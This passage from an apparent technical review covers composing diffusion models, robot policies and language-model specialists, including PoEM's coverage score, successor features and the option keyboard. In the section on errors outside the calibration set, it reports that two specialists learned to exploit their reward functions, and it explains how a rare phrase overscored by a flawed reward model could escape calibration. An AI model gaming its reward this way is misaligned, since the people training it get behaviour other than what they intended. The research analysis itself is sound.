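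Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, point out that the product is exact once the noise reaches zero. A sampler can therefore reach it through the intermediate distributions, provided it takes extra random steps at each noise level to settle into the current distribution before moving on. They add a Metropolis–Hastings test that accepts or rejects these steps. They estimate the density ratio it requires by adding up the score along a path between the start and end of each step.

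However, better sampling would not help the vehicle avoid the obstacle. Its two policies have equal variances, so averaging their scores introduces no error at any noise level, and the sampler produces a distribution centred on the obstacle.

### When composition gives the intended result

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, start by defining success. The user names the aspect that each model should contribute, such as the content of one image model and the style of another. A projective composition is any distribution that matches each model exactly in that model's aspect. To build one, they use a background model, b, and add up what each model changes relative to it:

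score = s_b + (s₁ − s_b) + (s₂ − s_b)

Suppose one policy raises a robot's left arm by 20 cm, another raises its right arm by 20 cm, and the background policy keeps both arms still, all with equal variances. Averaging the two policies' scores raises each arm by 10 cm. The formula raises both by 20 cm, a movement that neither policy makes.

Bradley and colleagues prove that this works if the coordinates divide into separate groups, one for each model. Each model may differ from the background only in its own group, which must be independent of the other coordinates. The groups must also be independent of one another in the background. Each group in the composition then has exactly the distribution its own model gives it. Ordinary denoising also samples the composition correctly, because noise affects each coordinate independently and so keeps the groups separate. Two arms carrying a tray together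 violate the conditions, because the height of one depends on the height of the other. The obstacle example violates them too, because both policies act on the same coordinate. With a background policy that steers straight ahead with the same variance, the formula again gives −x/σ².

The choice of background can determine the result. Bradley and colleagues combined image models that each placed one object at a fixed location. With an empty scene as the background, they could combine several objects before shadows and overlaps caused errors. When the background model showed one object at a random location, the combined images often contained no objects.

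A second theorem covers concepts that occupy no particular pixels, such as an oil-painting style. The product is still correct if some smooth, reversible change of coordinates would separate the concepts, even if that change is unknown. But ordinary denoising is guaranteed to sample the product correctly only when the change is a rotation or reflection of the original coordinates. In tests on coloured objects, yellow combined well with blue, cyan and magenta but not with red, green, brown or grey. More elaborate samplers failed as well, so a correct product can still be impractical to sample.

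### General Policy Composition

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, apply score averaging to robot policies that have learned the same task with different sensors or network designs. Their method, General Policy Composition, uses

s = w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂

with w between 0 and 1, which makes it a convex combination. They try values of w in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the highest success rate. In one test, running both policies took 0.13 seconds per action sequence, compared with 0.09 and 0.06 seconds for the policies alone.

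The theory treats both scores as imperfect estimates of one true score. If the true value is 1.0 and the estimates are 1.2 and 0.9, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give 1.0. If the estimates are 1.2 and 1.1, no convex combination is closer to the true value than 1.1. In general, the best combination has a mean squared error no larger than that of the better policy. The theory also shows that reducing the score error lowers an upper bound on the error in the final action.

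This argument applies to two policies that imitate the same behaviour, but not to policies meant to steer to opposite sides, which have no common true score. A smaller score error also doesn't always produce better samples. When Razafindralambo and colleagues averaged the scores of five image models, the training loss fell slightly, but a standard measure of image error was 4.98, compared with 4.79 for the average single model and 4.65 for the best.

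Cao and colleagues' results vary widely between tasks. The next table gives their results for RDT, a vision-language-action model, combined with a diffusion policy that uses 3D point measurements, on six simulated two-armed tasks with 100 episodes per setting. The last two columns give the lowest and highest success rates over weights from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Task | RDT alone | Point policy alone | Worst mixture | Best mixture |
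|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug | 13% | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| Open a laptop | 69% | 93% | 67% | 94% |
| Place a burger and fries | 46% | 72% | 55% | 83% |
| Put an object in a cabinet | 32% | 71% | 37% | 78% |
| Stack three bowls | 47% | 64% | 42% | 73% |
| Turn a switch | 30% | 71% | 42% | 59% |

On five of the six tasks, at least one mixing weight beat both policies, but every mixture did worse than the point policy at turning the switch. On two tasks, the worst mixture did worse than both policies. Cao and colleagues report an average of 72% for the composition, compared with 65% for the point policy. That average uses the best weight for each task, including a weight of zero for the switch, which is just the point policy. With a single weight for all six tasks, the best average in their data is 68.5%, so about half of the gain depends on choosing the weight separately for each task.

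The largest benefits came when both policies were moderately good. In placing an empty cup, an image policy with 42% success and a point policy with 62% reached 86% together. The two sensors probably lead to different mistakes, which is when averaging estimates should help most. When one policy is much weaker, it needs a small weight. On a lifting task, a policy with 13% success and one with 99% reached 92.5% with equal weights, but only 17% when the weaker policy had a weight of 0.8.

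Cao and colleagues also tried weights that change during denoising, to imitate a logical AND (actions that both policies favour) or a logical OR (actions that either policy favours). For two policies that averaged 39% and 30% across four tasks, fixed weights gave 41%, AND gave 65% and OR gave 64%. AND and OR should target quite different distributions, so their nearly equal scores suggest that much of the gain came from something they share, perhaps the way they sample.

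Cao and colleagues combined an image policy and a point policy on a real robot, testing each setting 20 times on each of four tasks. The best mixture for each task succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts, compared with 36 for the better single policy on each task. Mixtures that used the same weight on every task succeeded 33 to 37 times, compared with 31 for the image policy and 30 for the point policy. These fixed-weight mixtures all did better than either policy, but chance could easily produce margins this small in 80 attempts.

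## Predicting which new rewards a set of mixed policies can serve

General Policy Composition chooses its mixing weight by trying a handful of values and counting successes. With 20 specialists, trying weights in steps of 0.1 would mean testing about 20 million combinations, and for some new rewards none of them works. PoEM (Hamidieh and colleagues) replaces the search with a regression on a small set of scored responses. How well the regression fits also indicates whether any mix of the specialists can serve the new reward.

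### The span of the log-ratios

The log-ratio of specialist k for a response y to a prompt x is

φₖ(x, y) = log πₖ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the reference policy. It is positive for responses that training made more likely. PoEM builds policies of the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(α₁·φ₁(x, y) + … + αₙ·φₙ(x, y))

This is a geometric mixture with the reference policy as an extra component, whose exponent is one minus the sum of the weights. The weights therefore don't need to sum to one, and they can be negative. Whatever the weights, the mixture's log-ratio is a weighted sum of the specialists' log-ratios, plus a constant for each prompt. Apart from that constant, it is always in their span, which is the set of all such sums.

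The span also determines which rewards the library can serve exactly. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's log-ratio is the reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. Every mixture is therefore optimal for the reward β·(α₁·φ₁ + … + αₙ·φₙ), even if the specialists are badly trained.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. One specialist is optimal for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and another for rewards of 2, 1 and 0. After subtracting the averages, their log-ratios are (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Each is the negative of the other, so the two specialists span only one direction. Training on a new reward of 1 for the middle answer and 0 for the others would raise that answer's probability from 33% to 58%, but no mixture of the two specialists can raise it. A mixture can partly match a reward of 1 for the third answer alone.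 The closest fit is half of the first log-ratio, which gives the third answer 51%, compared with 58% after training.

### Fitting the weights and measuring coverage

PoEM starts with a calibration set of several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, drawn from the reference policy or from the specialists. It scores each response with the new reward and computes every specialist's log-ratio for it. It then subtracts each prompt's average from both, because a bonus that depends only on the prompt does not change the best policy. Marking the centred quantities with a tilde, the weights are those that minimise

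Σ (r̃ − β·(α₁·φ̃₁ + … + αₙ·φ̃ₙ))² + λ·(α₁² + … + αₙ²)

The sum runs over the calibration responses, and the term with λ discourages large weights. If the old reward functions are still available, PoEM can use their scores in place of the log-ratios. The advantage of the log-ratios is that they describe what each specialist learned, which may differ from what its reward was meant to teach.

The coverage score applies the fitted weights to prompts left out of the fit:

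coverage = 1 − Σ (r̃ − fitted value)² / Σ r̃²

A coverage of 1 means the log-ratios predict the new reward perfectly, and a coverage of 0 means they do no better than treating all responses to a prompt as equally good. In the example, coverage is 0.75 for the reward for the third answer and 0 for the reward for the middle answer.

*Drift* (2025) had already fitted weights of this kind to individual users' preferences. Its log-ratios compare one language model's probabilities with and without conditioning on an attribute, so it needs only a few of the user's choices and no retraining.

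There is a theoretical reason to use least squares. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, combine several cheap scores to imitate one expensive reward. They prove that, when the penalty β is large, the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the approximate one is close to

Var(r − fitted reward) / (2β²)

where the variance is over responses from the reference policy. With all weights at zero, the approximation is the reference policy and the formula contains the variance of the whole reward. Dividing one case by the other shows that, if the calibration responses come from the reference policy, a mixture leaves a fraction of about 1 − coverage of the original divergence. For the third answer in the example this predicts 0.25, and the exact fraction at β = 1 is 0.19.

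Sargood and colleagues also prove that no function of the easily obtained scores can predict variation in the harder-to-obtain reward that those scores contain no information about. Geometric mixing is more limited because it allows only weighted sums. In the example, the reward for the middle answer equals one minus the square of the first specialist's centred log-ratio. A small neural network, which Sargood and colleagues allow, could learn that relationship, but a mixture of logits cannot use it.

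### Twenty specialists and about six directions

To see how much of this space a real library spans, Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 20 rewards that a short program can compute from the text. Examples are vocabulary diversity, readability and the share of modal verbs. The training method was GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. They then measured the effective rank, a count of directions that gives less weight to minor ones:

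effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of variance along the i-th principal direction. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

The specialists' parameter changes had an effective rank of 19.4 out of a possible 20 and were nearly orthogonal, with a median cosine similarity of 0.02. Their log-ratios had an effective rank of only 6.3, about half that of the rewards. Both results can hold because orthogonal parameter changes can have the same effect on a network's output. For example, if a network outputs a + b, raising a by 1 has the same effect as raising b by 1.

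Parameter changes can still be informative in other settings. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies trained by reinforcement learning. They found that the similarity of changes in a small component that handles denoising timesteps correlated with how training on one task affected performance on others.

The text specialists share, among other things, a change in response length. Language models may also have few directions to begin with. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables of one model's logits across many prompts and responses have low approximate rank. Because that result concerns a single model, it makes overlap between specialists more plausible but does not establish it.

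The gap between the effective rank of the log-ratios and that of the rewards depends on the text used to measure it. For ten specialists trained on publicly available reward models, the effective rank on responses from the reference policy was 2.8 for the log-ratios and 7.0 for the rewards. On the specialists' own responses, it was 6.1 and 8.0. In a library of four specialists, the gap reversed on their own responses, with 2.8 for the log-ratios and 2.4 for the rewards. Specialists may look more alike on the reference policy's responses than on their own.

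A perfectly optimised specialist's log-ratio would be its reward divided by β, so the log-ratios of perfect specialists would span exactly as many directions as their rewards. The gap therefore exists only because real training falls short of the optimum. When PoEM serves a reward outside the span of the old rewards, it approximates the policy that a similar training run would produce, which may be some way from the theoretical optimum.

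### Rewards that combine old ones

The easier test uses new rewards that are weighted sums of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a policy on each combined reward and compared the mixture with that policy. In the table, reward error is 0 if a method matches the trained policy's gain in reward and 1 if it gains nothing. Relative KL is the mixture's divergence from the trained policy, divided by the reference policy's divergence from it, so a value below 1 means the mixture is closer to the trained policy than the reference policy is. All figures are medians.

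| Library | Error, fitted weights | Error, true weights | Error, top specialist alone | Error, second training run | Relative KL, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text rewards, GRPO | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 20 text rewards, DPO | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| Four reward models | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | – | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | – | 0.58 |

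The second training run repeats the first with a different random seed, which shows how much the outcome varies by chance. It exists for only nine of the 32 GRPO targets and six of the 32 DPO targets. On those nine GRPO targets, the mixture with true weights had the same median error as the second run, although the second run was closer on six. In the GRPO library, the top specialist (the one with the largest true weight) had a slightly smaller reward error than the mixture with fitted weights, so a small reward error alone is not strong evidence for mixing.

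With DPO, by contrast, which generates no new text during training, the mixtures gained about as much reward as the trained policy but were typically no closer to it in behaviour than the reference policy was. This is partly because DPO runs vary. A second run was only a little closer to the first than the reference policy was (an absolute divergence of 0.54, against 0.69 for the reference policy).

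The results for both text libraries depend on a strength factor, γ, that multiplies all the weights. GRPO rescales each reward by its spread, and DPO uses only the order of two responses. Both discard the size of the reward, so a policy trained on a combined reward gets updates as large as those of any specialist. A weighted average of the specialists' log-ratios is smaller than one specialist's log-ratio, because unrelated log-ratios partly cancel. With four unrelated specialists of equal size and weight, the average is half as large, so γ should be 2. Computing this correction requires only the specialists' log-ratios and no training on the new reward. Removing the token-by-token decoding error, by contrast, changed the reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations in six tests.

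### Rewards that the library has not seen

For the harder test, Hamidieh and colleagues left out each specialist in turn and predicted it from the others, making 50 predictions across three libraries. They allowed only non-negative weights, and at most eight of them for the library of reward models, so these mixtures could reach only part of the span. They counted a text reward as covered if its score was above 0.3. In the table, recovery is the share of the trained policy's reward gain that the mixture achieved.

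| Library | Recovery, covered | Recovery, uncovered | Relative KL, covered | Relative KL, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text rewards, GRPO | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| 20 text rewards, DPO | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 2.01 |
| Ten reward models | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Of the 23 covered predictions, 16 were closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was, compared with 8 of the 27 uncovered ones. Six of the seven exceptions among the covered predictions came from the DPO library. Within each library, predictions with higher coverage tended to have lower reward error (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.81). The researchers had set the 0.3 threshold using earlier outputs from the same specialists, so the split between covered and uncovered is not a fully independent test, but the rank correlations do not depend on the threshold.

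The threshold does not carry over to other libraries. In the library of ten reward models, all ten scored below 0.3, so "covered" there means the higher-scoring half. For that library, the researchers used a different version of the score, which compares responses written by the same specialist. They chose it before generating any text with the mixtures, and it predicted the order of recovery better than the standard version (a correlation of 0.81 versus 0.45). In the library of four reward models, every held-out reward scored below 0.12, yet the mixtures recovered 56–83% of the gain. Those reward models largely agree, so a policy trained on one also does well on the others.

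Increasing the strength γ did little for uncovered rewards. In the GRPO library, raising γ from 0.5 to 2 lifted median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for covered rewards, while uncovered rewards reached only 0.26 and their mixtures moved away from the trained policy. Even with γ tuned separately for each reward against the trained policy, median recovery was 0.60 for uncovered rewards and 1.04 for covered ones. This fits the three-answer example, where multiplying (−1, 0, 1) by any number never favours the middle answer.

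A policy can lie within the span even when its reward does not, as the held-out reward model OASST-Pythia-1.4B illustrates. The other nine rewards explained only 21% of the variation in the held-out model's scores, and a fit to the other specialists' log-ratios explained 16%. But those log-ratios explained 82% of the variation in the held-out specialist's log-ratio. A suitable mixture therefore nearly existed, but finding its weights would have required the trained policy that PoEM is supposed to replace. The weights fitted to the reward recovered only 43% of the gain.

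A larger library does not always give better predictions either. Another test used Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, as the target. Five specialists trained on smaller reward models from the same family recovered the whole gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts their mixture was closer to the target policy than a second training run was. Nine specialists trained on unrelated reward models recovered 60%. Pooling all 14 recovered 88%, less than the best single specialist in the pool. Adding specialists cannot shrink the span, so the loss must have come from the choice of weights. This result covers only one target, but it suggests choosing specialists trained on related rewards rather than simply collecting more of them.

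The image experiment used 13 specialists built on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older image generator. Mixing twelve of them recovered, on average, 67% of the gain of the held-out thirteenth, ranging from 25% for aesthetic score to 107% for agreement between image and caption. The mixing weights were fitted to the held-out specialist's own output at every denoising step, on three prompts. The experiment is therefore evidence about the span, not about how well PoEM would predict an image model that nobody has trained.

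### Errors outside the calibration set

Hamidieh and colleagues also prove that if the fitted reward is within ε of the new reward for every possible response, apart from a constant for each prompt, then the whole-response mixture scores at most 2ε below the optimum on the penalised objective. The bound is 2ε because swapping one reward for the other changes any policy's score by at most ε, and comparing the mixture with the optimal policy requires a swap for each.

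Coverage cannot establish that condition, because it averages over a sample. Suppose one response in 100,000 contains a phrase that a flawed reward model scores 15 points too high, with β = 1. The optimal policy would use the phrase about 97% of the time, because the extra reward multiplies the phrase's odds by e¹⁵, or roughly 3.3 million. A calibration set of 1,600 responses from the reference policy, about the number used for the text rewards, would have a 98% chance of not containing the phrase, and coverage could still be close to 1.

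Such exploits matter in practice to anyone who uses PoEM to preview a reward before training on it. Two of the specialists in these experiments, one trained for harmlessness and one on a public reward model called SteamSHP, learned to exploit their rewards in full-length runs, so the researchers used earlier checkpoints instead. A preview built from specialists that don't exploit their rewards could look fine even if full training on the new reward would produce a policy that exploits it.

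Log-ratios can also be unreliable on unfamiliar text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared rewards read from a language model's log-ratios with those from a separate output layer on the same kind of model. The log-ratios often generalised worse, particularly when the wording changed. Weights that fit the calibration responses may therefore fit poorly on the text the mixture generates, and a stronger mixture moves further from the reference policy's text. All the language specialists in the PoEM experiments were versions of one 0.6-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether larger models would share as few directions.

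## Choosing actions by the values of several policies

PoEM and the other mixing methods combine the probabilities that policies give to actions. An agent that compares the policies' action values instead can take an action that no policy in the library would choose. But the policies learned their values under the old rewards, so the agent first needs their values under the new reward.

### Successor features

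Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that share one environment and differ only in their reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of measured quantities, such as parcels delivered and energy used, and w is a list of weights, which is the only part that changes with a new task. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

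The successor features of policy i are the expected discounted sums of these quantities when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy:

ψᵢ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γ·φ(s₁, a₁) + γ²·φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

with s₀ = s and a₀ = a. Because the weights are constant, the policy's action value for the new task is

Qᵢ(s, a) = w · ψᵢ(s, a)

Any algorithm that learns action values can also learn successor features, by treating each feature as a reward. If the new weights are unknown, regressing observed rewards on the features can estimate them. With one feature for each state-action pair, the successor features are the occupancy measure of a run that starts with state s and action a, divided by 1 − γ.

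### Generalized policy improvement

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) takes, in each state, the action for which the largest of the values Q₁(s, a), …, Qₙ(s, a) is highest.

Suppose an agent stands on a line with an apple one step to its left and a berry two steps to its right. It can step left, step right or stay. The library holds one policy that walks to the apple and stops there, and one that walks to the berry and stops there. The features count the apples and berries collected. With γ = 0.9, the successor features at the start are:

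| First action | Then follow the apple policy | Then follow the berry policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | (1, 0.73) |
| Stay | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| Right | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.9) |

If the new task gives a reward of 1 for each fruit, the highest value in the table is 1.73, for stepping left and then following the berry policy. The agent steps left, collects the apple and walks back to the berry. Neither policy takes this path, and followed alone they earn only 1 and 0.9. The same table also works for other tasks. If apples give a reward of −0.5 instead, stepping left is worth at most 0.23, so the agent goes right.

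Each step on this path is one that some library policy would take, but GPI can also choose an action that none of them would take. Suppose one policy picks an action with features (1, 0), another picks one with (0, 1), and a third available action has (0.8, 0.8). With equal weights, GPI takes the third action, which no arithmetic mixture of the two policies would take.

The proof that GPI is at least as good as every policy in the library follows from looking one step ahead. Let Qmax(s, a) be the largest of the policies' values and π the GPI policy. Policy i's value is the immediate reward plus γ times its expected value at the next state s′, where it takes its own action. That later value cannot exceed Qmax(s′, π(s′)), because π picks the action with the highest Qmax. This holds for every i, so

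Qmax(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γ·E[Qmax(s′, π(s′))]

Applying the inequality again to the Qmax on the right replaces it with another reward earned under π and a Qmax term one step later. After n rounds, that term is multiplied by γⁿ, which shrinks to zero. The rewards add up to the return from following π, so Qmax(s, a) ≤ Qπ(s, a).

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the proof does not depend on successor features. The proof does require all the values to refer to the same new reward. The next section covers combining the optimal values of different tasks, which is a different operation.

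Barreto and colleagues also bound the distance from the best possible policy. If each library policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ and the values are exact, GPI loses at most

2 · φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ / (1 − γ)

where φmax is the greatest length of the feature vector. The closer the new task is to one that the library has already solved, the smaller the possible loss. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, φmax = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10. A nearest task at distance 0.1 limits the loss to 2, while at distance 0.5 the limit is 10, which rules out nothing.

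In the main experiment, an agent collected objects in four connected rooms on its way to a goal, and the rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, successor features with GPI more than doubled the average return of an older method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agent kept learning during every task, so recombination accounts for only part of the gain. The evidence from a simulated robot arm is cleaner because the arm trained on four of twelve target positions and also improved on the other eight.

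### A path that the method misses

The guarantee compares GPI only with the policies in the library, which may all be far from optimal. Suppose that in the start state, action c gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the run, while action a gives no reward and leads to a second state. There, action b gives a reward of 1, action d gives 0, and both end the run. At γ = 0.9, the best plan is a and then b, with a return of 0.9. But if every policy in the library picks d in the second state, a has value 0 under all of them, so GPI takes c and gets a return of only 0.1.

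If the agent reached the second state, GPI would choose b there, since b gives a reward of 1 whichever policy the agent follows next. But the value of a at the start is calculated as if the agent will go on to d. GPI improves the current action without accounting for the improvements it would make later. Learning the action values of the GPI policy would show that a has a value of 0.9, and a second round of improvement would then find the best plan. This is ordinary policy iteration, though, and it requires the extra learning that GPI was meant to avoid.

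For the same reason, adding a policy to the library can make the result worse, even if all values are exact. If d gave a reward of 0.2, the library's value for a would be 0.18, so GPI would take a, then b, and earn 0.9. Suppose that c, instead of ending the run, leads to a state where the old policies earn little and a new policy brings the total to 0.5. With the new policy in the library, GPI takes c and earns only 0.5. The guarantee still holds, because no single library policy earns more. GPI does at least as well as each policy in any subset of the library, but not always as well as GPI applied to that subset. Barreto and colleagues overstate this when they write that GPI does at least as well as a policy based on any subset.

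The successor feature sets of Brantley and colleagues avoid the problem by working backwards over all policies instead of a fixed list. Each step combines every first action with every achievable future, which here includes a followed by b. The resulting set contains an optimal policy for any weighted sum of the features. However, the method requires a model of the environment, and the exact set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps.

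### The option keyboard

Now let d yield one unit of a second feature, so that the library makes more sense. It holds a single policy, trained for the second feature, which takes a and then d. Its successor features are:

| State | Action | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | 0 | 0.9 |
| Start | c | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | b | 1 | 0 |
| Second | d | 0 | 1 |

The new task still pays only for the first feature. Its weights are (1, 0), and GPI still takes c.

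Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, let the weights change during a run. With weights (0, 1) at the start, a scores 0.9 and c scores 0, so the agent takes a. These weights misdescribe the task, but they lead it to the right state. With weights (1, 0) in this second state, b scores 1 and d scores 0, so the agent takes b and earns the full 0.9.

Constant weights of (1, 0.5) would also work in a problem this small, but larger problems may need quite different weights in different states. Negative weights can help too. With weights of (−1, 0) at the start, the score is −0.1 for c and 0 for a.

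Reaching the extra behaviours requires finding these weights. A second policy, the meta-policy, learns from the true reward which weights to use in each state, while the successor features stay fixed. This is often easier than learning which actions to take, because the same weights can serve for many steps in a row.

The name comes from Richard Sutton's piano analogy, in which each skill is a key and a weighted combination of skills is a chord. In the original version, a chord lasts until a special termination action scores highest, so plain GPI is the case of a single chord that never ends.

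Barreto and colleagues tried this in a grid world where an agent had to keep its stocks of two nutrients within target ranges. The stocks fell at every step and each food contained the nutrients in different proportions, so the most useful food kept changing. The keyboard combined two basic skills in eight ways by giving each nutrient a weight of −1, 0 or 1. An agent limited to the two basic skills did well or badly depending on the target ranges, while the keyboard produced useful behaviour even where those skills were of little use alone.

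They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in three directions 120 degrees apart, then used the keyboard to steer it to moving targets. A meta-policy with eight directions to choose from took longer to learn than one with four, but eventually performed better. The robot relied on combined skills mostly for directions far from the three it had practised.

### Libraries that cover every weighting

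Another remedy is to choose the library so that GPI always finds the optimum. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weighting of the features. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, prove that GPI over such a set is optimal for every linear task. This holds because the set contains an optimal policy for the task, and GPI is at least as good as that policy.

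Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set one policy at a time. In White's example from the first section, with the added action worth (20, 20), it starts at the extreme weightings and finds the policies worth (30, 0) and (0, 30). If the better of their two scores is plotted against the weight on the first objective, the plot has a corner at 0.5, where both policies score 15. The largest possible improvement from a new policy is always at a corner, so SFOLS trains there next and finds the policy worth (20, 20). The new corners are at 1/3 and 2/3. Training there brings no improvement, so the set is complete.

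Coverage sets can be very large. Suppose an agent walks through ten rooms and in each takes either a coin or an item found only in that room. There are eleven features, one for coins and one for each room's item. The best policy takes an item wherever its weight exceeds that of a coin, so each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choices is the only optimum for some weights. A complete coverage set therefore needs 1,024 policies, and each additional room doubles that number.

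GPI can work with far fewer policies. In the ten rooms, one policy is enough because a choice in one room doesn't affect the next, so comparing immediate rewards gives the right answer. In Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem with a trade-off between a treasure's value and the time a submarine takes to reach it, GPI recovered the entire coverage set from three trained policies. The two-step example shows why using fewer policies can't work for every problem.

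### Choosing base policies for the keyboard

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, ask which policies a keyboard needs to solve every linear task. Their algorithm, OKB, starts with one policy trained on a single weighting and trains a meta-policy that takes the task's weights as input. It then checks whether, in any of the corner tasks, some action would earn more than the one the trained keyboard takes. If so, the keyboard cannot express the best policy for that task. The algorithm chooses the task with the largest average shortfall, trains a new base policy on it, drops any redundant policies and retrains the meta-policy. It stops when no corner task fails this check.

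They prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every linear task and has no more base policies than the coverage set. The two can have equally many, for example if the best policy for each weighting walks down a different, unconnected corridor. The keyboard needs fewer when the best policy for one task is a combination of policies for others. In the two-step example, the coverage set has two policies, a then b and a then d, and the keyboard needs only one of them.

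The proof assumes that training always finds an optimal base policy and that meta-policy training succeeds whenever a suitable meta-policy exists. Neither is guaranteed for neural networks. In the experiments, the researchers also estimated the shortfalls from sampled data and limited meta-policy training to five rounds of new corner tasks.

The keyboard can also handle some rewards that are not linear. Suppose the agent passes through two rooms, takes an apple or a berry in each, and earns a reward of 1 only if it leaves with one of each. Any fixed, unequal weighting of apples and berries favours the same fruit in both rooms, but the keyboard can use weights that favour apples in the first room and berries in the second. More generally, Alegre and colleagues prove that the keyboard can represent the best policy if, in each state, that policy's action is also the action of some policy that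 is optimal for a linear task. They prove this by choosing, for each state, a linear task whose optimal policy takes the same action as the best policy, and using the weights that the meta-policy would give for that task.

For some rewards, a keyboard still cannot choose the best action. Suppose four actions end the run with features (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The last action's features are the average of the other three, so its score is always the average of their scores. At least one of the others therefore scores higher under any weights except (0, 0), which the method does not allow. If the last action has the highest true reward, no keyboard with these features can choose it. Alegre and colleagues prove that such tasks exist even when the keyboard has a full coverage set.

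In a comparison over 15 random seeds, OKB and SFOLS had the same number of environment steps per round, but OKB had to spend half of its steps on the meta-policy. In Minecart, where a cart collects two ores while saving fuel, OKB came close to the optimum with two or three base policies. On a task in which a robot arm moves a block, its advantage over SFOLS grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. Choosing the training tasks carefully mattered less there, because a version of OKB that chose them at random caught up with the standard version as features were added and the keyboard gained more ways to express an action.

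Another test used a non-linear reward. On a 10 × 10 grid with five items of each of two types, the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. OKB solved this task. An earlier method with one policy per feature also solved it but took longer, and a standard deep Q-learning agent that started from scratch failed.

### Valuing sequences of policies

GPI evaluates each action by assuming that the agent then follows a single policy for the rest of the run. Suppose an agent on an open grid has to reach a goal three cells up and three to the right. Its library holds one policy that always goes up and one that always goes right. No single step followed by either policy reaches the goal, so every action has a value of 0 and GPI cannot rank them.

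*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) also assigns values to plans that switch from one policy to another. After each step, the plan switches to its next policy with a fixed probability α. With α = 1/9 and γ = 0.9, going up and then right is worth about 0.05, because the switch comes after exactly three steps only 8.8% of the time. This small value is still enough to determine which way the agent goes. The agent takes one action, recomputes the values and chooses again, so it never carries out the random switches.

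Valuing these plans requires no new training. For each library policy, a generative model has already learned to sample states that the policy will visit after a random number of steps. To value a switch, the method samples a state from the first policy's model and passes it to the second policy's model as a starting point. Averaging the reward over such samples gives the value. The reward can be any function of state and action, and need not be a weighted sum of features.

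The GPI guarantee carries over if, for every plan in the set, the set also includes what remains of that plan after its first switch. For example, a set that includes "first, second, third" must also include "second, third", because the agent follows that plan after the first switch. Thakoor and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the guarantee can fail without this property.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with policies for walking up, down, left and right. Over 100 test episodes for each of five training runs, plain GPI reached the target about 48% of the time, and plans with one switch reached it about 99% of the time. When both succeeded, the plans with a switch were nearly always faster. The number of plans grows quickly, from 16 with one switch between four policies to 64 with two. The method still fails on the two-step example, because all the library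 policies take d in the second state, so every sequence of them does too.

### Errors, missing features and changed environments

When action values are estimated, GPI's guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in any policy's action values. This is 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99. Taking a maximum also tends to select overestimates, and each policy added to the library could introduce another. The keyboard is less affected because its meta-policy learns from the true reward and can compensate for faulty successor features, as long as some weights still select the right action.

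If a reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the usual approach is to use the closest reward that is. If the two differ by at most δ at every step, GPI falls short of the best library policy by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), by the argument behind PoEM's bound. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) also uses the largest difference between rewards to bound the loss for arbitrary tasks. These bounds help little if the features omit what the task rewards, for example if they count fruit but the reward is for staying out of a particular place.

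Using one feature for every possible transition would make every reward linear in the features, but a problem with 100 states and four actions would need 40,000 of them. Some networks learn a smaller set of features together with the policies, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) guarantees optimality only for rewards in the linear span of those features.

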